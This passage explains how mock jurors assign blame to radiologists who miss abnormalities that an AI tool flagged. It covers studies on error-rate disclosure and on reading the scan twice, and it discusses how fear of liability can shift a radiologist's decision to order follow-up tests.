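A radiologist deciding whether to overrule an AI alarm may also think about how the decision would look in court, as two of the Munich readers did. Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues have measured how potential jurors judge such decisions. In a 2025 study with more than 1,300 participants, people judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if AI had found it. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing what the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. Giving participants the AI's error rates softened the judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

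Error rates matter here because a juror sees only the one alarm that turned out to be correct. When most alarms are false, as in the aneurysm example, a radiologist who rejects one is usually right. A juror who does not know this will judge the radiologist with hindsight, as the MRI reviewers did.

The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. If equal numbers of jurors read each version, the 95% confidence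 interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were rewarding the procedure rather than a better outcome for the patient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers think reading twice takes longer but should, in theory, prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias. Their experiment measured blame, so it did not test whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate.

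Fear of blame can also change a radiologist's decision when the evidence stays the same. The typical radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment should order follow-up when the chance of disease is above one in three. If missing something the AI had flagged were twice as bad for her as any other miss, her threshold for flagged cases would fall to one in five. She would then send a patient with a 25% chance of disease for more tests if the AI had flagged something, but not otherwise. This would look like automation bias, although she might not believe the AI at all. Showing her the output later would not remove this pressure, since the flag would still be on record.

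A recorded first opinion could also count against a radiologist. If she noted a cancer and then dismissed it because the AI had marked nothing, the file would show that her first opinion was right. The mock jurors did not judge such a case. According to a report on the study in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces a radiologist's liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.
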